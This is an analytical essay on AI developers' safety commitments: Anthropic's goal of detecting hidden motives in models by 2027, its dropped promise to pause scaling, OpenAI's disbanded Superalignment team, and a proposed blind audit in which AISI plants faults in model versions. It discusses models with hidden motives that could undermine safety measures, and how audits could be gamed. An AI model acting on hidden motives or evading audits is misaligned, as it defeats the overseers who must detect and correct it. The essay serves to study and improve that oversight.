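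This approach requires someone to judge whether safety has kept up, which is difficult. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is so immature, and his group would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can measure computing power far more easily than they can measure alignment. But a cap provides no way to judge when the extra time has achieved its purpose. The two approaches could work together, with a cap now and a safety test once researchers have one that works.

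A waiting period has the same limitation as a cap, because it ends after 14 or 90 days regardless of what researchers have learned about the model. None of the five principles mentions interpretability, and Anthropic's experiment does not require a scan before the wait ends. Until such a requirement exists, developers who keep scaling, even somewhat more slowly, are still relying on safeguards they expect to have later.

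### What the developers have done so far

The clearest dispute about whether Anthropic's actions match its words was the October exchange between Amodei and Calvin. Calvin listed nine items, including the computing deals, other signs of speed, and the fact that Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks. He also criticised a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally, and a draft bill the company shared with Congress. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing no law.

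Amodei welcomed the scrutiny and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day. He said the items about speed predated his call for pacing, and that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. He then listed costly choices the company had made for safety or its principles. Besides those already mentioned, they included delaying Mythos, a dispute with the Department of War, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

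These sacrifices show that Anthropic will give up money and political favour, but most of them do not answer Calvin's point about speed. Only the delay to Mythos clearly concerns timing, and it need not have slowed Anthropic's research. The computing deals came before the call for pacing, but that is not a sufficient defence, because the chips already ordered will speed up the company's research for years. The criticism over the bill may have worked, since a month later Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly be a floor that states could exceed.

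So far, Anthropic's progress has not visibly slowed. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Amodei's appeal with METR's finding that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The contrast is a little unfair, since METR's assessment covered October, only weeks after the first essay, and Anthropic did not announce its 14-day wait until the end of November. Anthropic and OpenAI had already slowed some of their reinforcement learning after the summer's incidents.

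But the wait is too short to reverse the acceleration. Even if it added the maximum of 14 days to every ten-week cycle like the one between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's progress would slow by a sixth and still be about 1.7 times as fast as before the acceleration.

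## What happens if the goal slips

As of 6 December 2026, Anthropic has not missed its detection goal. More than a year remains if "by 2027" allows any time within that year. But auditors would have to get much better at finding hidden motives, so the goal could easily slip. Amodei announced the goal in a sentence about investing more in interpretability, and did not say what the company would do if it missed the goal.

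Since then, Anthropic does not seem to have reported progress on the goal, moved its date or withdrawn it. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of its main safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The detection goal is not on the list of 19 October or in the archive of earlier goals. Its absence does not mean the company has abandoned it, because Amodei set it in a personal essay before the roadmap existed. An obvious place to report on it would be the yearly Public Benefit Report, in which Anthropic (2026) assesses its progress towards five aims, one of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved".

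### What a slip would imply

Suppose a family moves to a distant suburb where a railway station is due to open in 2027. If they moved only because of the railway, a long delay should make them reconsider. If they also wanted a garden and good schools, they may sensibly stay. Neighbours who see them stay can't tell whether the railway was their only reason for moving.

A developer that scales only because it expects to understand its models in time has less reason to continue if the interpretability goal slips, but it need not stop immediately. A missed date is evidence that the research is slower than hoped, and the race model gives a rough idea of how strong that evidence is.

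Suppose that in April 2025 a developer thought interpretability was equally likely to progress quickly, with a median wait of 2 years for understanding, or slowly, with a median wait of 7.5 years. If the median wait for danger is 2 years, understanding has a 50% chance of coming first in the fast case and 21% in the slow one, or about 36% overall. If neither understanding nor danger has arrived by the end of 2027, the probability of the fast case falls from a half to about a third, and the overall chance falls to 31%. To get back to 36%, the developer would have to slow scaling enough to lengthen the median wait for danger by about six months.

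Such a developer therefore has reason to delay scaling by months if the goal slips, but not to stop permanently. A developer with other sufficient reasons to scale need not delay.

If the goal slips and Anthropic keeps up its pace, outsiders will learn very little about whether its scaling depends on expecting to understand its models. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it does. If Anthropic had promised to slow down after a slip, a company whose scaling did depend on that expectation might carry on anyway in 10% of cases, and one whose scaling did not in 95%. Seeing Anthropic carry on would then lower the observer's estimate from 50% to about 10%. Without a promise, even a company whose scaling depends on the expectation can easily carry on by setting a later date or pointing to another safeguard. If it does so in 80% of cases, and the other kind of company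 still does in 95%, the estimate falls only to about 46%.

Without a stated consequence for missing the goal, a developer can cite the prospect of understanding while it looks good and give other reasons when it doesn't. There is no sign that Amodei left the consequence out for this purpose, and few researchers say what they will give up if a project runs late.

### Four ways to respond

A developer whose goal slips can move the date, redefine success, rely on another safeguard or slow down. Any of these can be reasonable. Anthropic's handling of its other goals gives some idea of how it might choose.

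| Goal on Anthropic's roadmap | Target date | Stated confidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use interpretability in audits to find what behavioural methods miss | 1 October 2026 | Moderate | Retired 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as all bug bounty participants together | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Met 6 October |
| Study how work would run under extreme security, first phase | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | None given | Broadly met 30 September |
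| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | High | Met 29 March |
| Propose policies on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | None given | Open |

Only the goal on audits names interpretability, and none of the open goals does.

Anthropic moved the date for the security study in May because it wanted to put the resources into more basic security work that it expected to do more good. It then broadly met the new date. A later deadline can therefore mean that a company has found a better use for its resources, but outsiders can judge this only if the company explains the change.

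Redefining success is harder to recognise. When Anthropic retired the audit goal, it pointed to the interpretability evidence in its system cards. This is a lower standard than the goal's, because that evidence may add nothing to behavioural tests. But Anthropic did not claim to have met the goal, and it admitted that its testing had fallen short. It also stopped routinely checking its training data against Claude's constitution, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. Anthropic's account looks more like honest reporting than an attempt to redefine success.

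Lindsey announced the interpretability team's new priorities on 3 December. The team gave reasons other than a retreat from the detection goal, though the change could also look like one. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, and it had no such deadline.

Anthropic already relies heavily on other safeguards. Its August Risk Report gives four reasons to think the company has not missed severe, pervasive misalignment, and interpretability contributes mainly to one of them, the alignment assessment. Anthropic made this argument before any slip, but it suggests the company could miss the detection goal without having to change much in its case for releasing models.

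The company has also slowed down a little, with its 14-day wait and its cuts to reinforcement learning, but Amodei did not give a delay in interpretability as a reason for pacing. Anthropic has so far used all four responses in some form, though none clearly because of the detection goal.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI once set a more ambitious goal, also for 2027. In July 2023, Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment*. They aimed to solve within four years the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI.

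Their plan was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to multiply its work. To check that the researcher was aligned, they would automate the search for bad behaviour and for problems in a model's internals (automated interpretability). They would also train misaligned models on purpose to see whether their methods caught them.

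OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over the four years. This was a large promise for 2023, but the amount was fixed. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, that amount would be less than 7% of the total after one year and about 0.25% after four.

Sutskever and Leike wrote in the announcement that solving the problem included convincing other researchers that they had solved it. They hoped that their findings would help people plan appropriately even if the two did not reach very high confidence. But they did not name a test or a judge, and OpenAI did not promise to build more slowly if they failed.

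The team did publish research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised the much stronger GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising superintelligence. GPT-4 often outperformed its supervisor, though it usually fell short of its full ability. Members of the team also worked on the autoencoder that found 16 million features in GPT-4.

On 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI announced its new model GPT-4o, Sutskever and Leike left. OpenAI dissolved the team within days, ten months into the four years, and said it was spreading the work across its research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never came close to giving it the promised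 20%. Leike joined Anthropic the same month.

OpenAI did not strictly miss the target, because the four years end in July 2027, but it broke up the team responsible long before anyone could judge the result. This shows how a dated goal can lose its force well before the date. Outsiders could not see how much computing power the team received, and nothing required OpenAI to change its plans when the team closed. The closure does not prove that the company had stopped caring, since it continued to do alignment research, and spreading safety researchers across a company can make sense.

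### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, by contrast, did set a consequence from the start. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels used for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time, and Level 3 was for models that could make catastrophic misuse much more likely or showed early signs of acting autonomously. Higher levels required stricter safeguards, and Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if those safeguards were not ready.

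Anthropic said it would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, using tests that gave a warning well before the dangerous level. If a model triggered the warning and the safeguards were missing, the company would stop training while staff investigated. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Interpretability became relevant at level 4, which Anthropic described only roughly. The company thought it would need enough progress in interpretability, alignment training and evaluation to make an "affirmative case" that its models would not undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe. The announcement gave the example of using interpretability to demonstrate that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically, which was still an unsolved research problem. The rule would encourage the company to solve such problems "as a way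 to unlock further scaling".

This was very close to the strong version of the justification, including the consequence that scaling would stop if the understanding did not arrive. But Anthropic warned that its ideas for level 4 were speculative, and it later left the higher levels largely undefined.

Anthropic emphasized the promise publicly. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". As late as May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

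By then Anthropic had made smaller changes. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, because dangerous abilities did not fall neatly into levels. In May, the month it first activated the level 3 safeguards, it stopped requiring them to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the threats at that level did not depend much on such theft. That is plausible, but the timing could also suggest that Anthropic was adjusting the standard to fit what it had achieved, and the public record does not show whether it was.

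On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. Under version 3, the company publishes safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress toward them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

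In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic (2026) said that telling whether a model had crossed a threshold was much harder than it had expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

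Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but this mostly did not happen. It thought a company might not be able to meet the highest standards alone, and cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that protecting models against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have written easy requirements for level 4 and announced that it had met them, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

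Competition was another reason. In the current policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. The company acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

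This was a real change of position. Anthropic had written in a footnote to its 2023 policy that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It had allowed for loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, but ordinary commercial competition is not that kind of emergency.

An Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One critic replied that a company has not committed to pausing if it "can simply change the commitment any time", and recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic staff had presented the policy as binding. Another critic believed that people had made career decisions because of it. The employee asked for specific examples of who had promised what, and pointed to earlier writings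 that recommended escape clauses and aimed at regulation rather than a voluntary pause.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not.

The critics are right about what the promise meant to readers, because the 2023 text gave a clear rule with a narrow exception. Few readers would have guessed that Anthropic would drop the rule once it thought a pause unwise. But Anthropic is also right that a threshold nobody can measure is a poor trigger for a pause.

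The employee had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, which weakens the suspicion that the company changed the rule because it was about to have to obey it. That suspicion comes from the timing. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) had noted that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required a detailed case about the risks of misalignment. The employee also openly gave the prospect of a forced pause as a reason for the rewrite, explaining that it put pressure on staff to judge models less capable than they might be.

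### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 3 still commits Anthropic to delay in two cases. If the company builds a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at its level can make such an argument, it will delay if necessary to match them. In other cases it can pause but doesn't promise to.

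A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research roughly doubles the pace of progress, whether observed or expected. In November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the second test, based on what it expected from future models. So the promises may now depend mainly on its competitors. With OpenAI and Google so close, Anthropic will struggle to find clear evidence that neither can catch up soon.

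The promise to match careful competitors takes effect only after all the other companies have put strong safeguards in place. If every company adopted the same wording, each could wait for the rest to go first.

Interpretability still appears in the policy, as part of the alignment assessments planned for highly capable models. But that plan only summarises goals set elsewhere, and the company retired the relevant goal three weeks before announcing that it had met the threshold. The company still runs the assessments, but it has no public target for what interpretability must add to them.

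### A promise with a consequence

Anthropic has shown that it can write a testable goal. To meet its goal on jailbreaks, it compared an automated system with the participants in its bug bounties, who earn rewards for getting past its safeguards against biological weapons. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions and three versions of the safeguards, the system beat the best human attempt 23 times and matched it once. It needed one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, and missing the goal would have had no consequences.

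A conditional commitment for the detection goal could add both missing parts. The table gives an example.

| Element | Draft terms |
|---|---|
| Test | A blind audit of 60 versions of a current frontier model, 30 of which have a planted fault |
| Pass mark | Auditors identify at least 24 of the 30 faults, including 6 that a team using only behavioural methods misses, and wrongly accuse no more than 3 sound models |
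| Date | 31 December 2027 |
| Judge | AISI, which plants the faults, keeps them secret and publishes the result |
| Limit after a failure | For six months, the company trains no model with more computing power than its largest so far, and uses no newer model for capability research. It then takes a new test. |

The pass mark separates good tools from mediocre ones fairly well. Auditors who can find 60% of such faults would identify at least 24 out of 30 only about 2% of the time, while auditors who can find 90% would do so about 97% of the time. A pass would be strong evidence that Anthropic could detect most faults of the kinds tested, though it would not show that any particular model is safe. The six-month limit matches the delay the earlier calculation suggested after a slip.

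Building the test would be expensive, but it would cost little compared with the computing deals Anthropic has already signed. AISI would also need deep access to the company's models. It is harder to say whether such a promise would work as intended.

### Whether it would punish honesty

A company that announced an ambitious goal would risk having to slow down, and it could avoid that risk by announcing no goal. Companies might therefore set easy goals or none, and the public would know less about what they were trying to do.

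This is a good reason not to attach consequences to every research goal. Researchers should be able to aim high and fail. But a rule could require any developer to pass the audit before building models beyond a certain capability, so that a company couldn't avoid the limit by not announcing a goal.

Anthropic's experience suggests that consequences for missing a standard help when people know roughly how to meet it. The company credits its policy with pushing it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse. The employee who led the policy's rewrite found that level 4, which seemed out of reach, did not inspire the same urgency. Detecting hidden motives may be more like level 4. A company that could not meet the standard for years would probably abandon a promise to wait indefinitely, so a fixed six-month limit is more credible, though it demands less.

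### Whether companies would game it

Companies could train their auditors to recognise the kinds of faults AISI tends to plant. AISI could make this harder by keeping the faults secret and changing them for every test, but it would still have to compare the results with faults that people later discovered in released models.

Repeating the test also makes weak tools more likely to pass by luck. Auditors who can find 60% of faults would have about an 8% chance of reaching 24 at least once in five attempts, which is tolerable when each failure brings another six-month delay. If companies could retake the test every week, one with weak tools would soon pass.

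A developer could also get around a cap on computing power by improving its training methods, so the draft also bars newer models from capability research, though someone would have to check what staff used them for. Whoever judges the audit could also come under pressure. Anthropic's current policy requires that its outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company, have no close personal ties to people there, and do not depend entirely on such companies for their income. The same rules would suit the audit's judge.

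The easiest way to escape a voluntary promise is to rewrite it. Anthropic's board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which now elects most of the board, before approving changes to the 2023 policy, but this requirement did not preserve the promise to pause. A company could agree to give a year's notice before any weakening takes effect. It could still change its mind, but it could no longer loosen the promise weeks before a test it expected to fail.

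### Whether it would bind only one company

If Anthropic alone failed the audit and slowed down, OpenAI or Google DeepMind could overtake it. This is Anthropic's best argument for version 3, and it would still apply if the audit were better.

The three leading developers could address this by each promising to follow the rule once the other two had signed the same promise, so that none would risk being bound alone. This avoids the waiting problem in Anthropic's current wording, because a company can sign before anyone has built the safeguards. The companies might need the antitrust waiver that Amodei has requested.

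Chinese developers would still be free to continue. The American lead of three to nine months might not cover a six-month limit, and would almost certainly not cover two such limits in a row. Some of the limit's effect would then depend on export controls or an agreement with China.

A law could bind every developer in the country, including any that refused to sign. Anthropic has promised that by 15 January 2027 it will either publish policy proposals on the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. Any proposals could include an audit of this kind, which would give lawmakers a way to decide when developers may speed up again.
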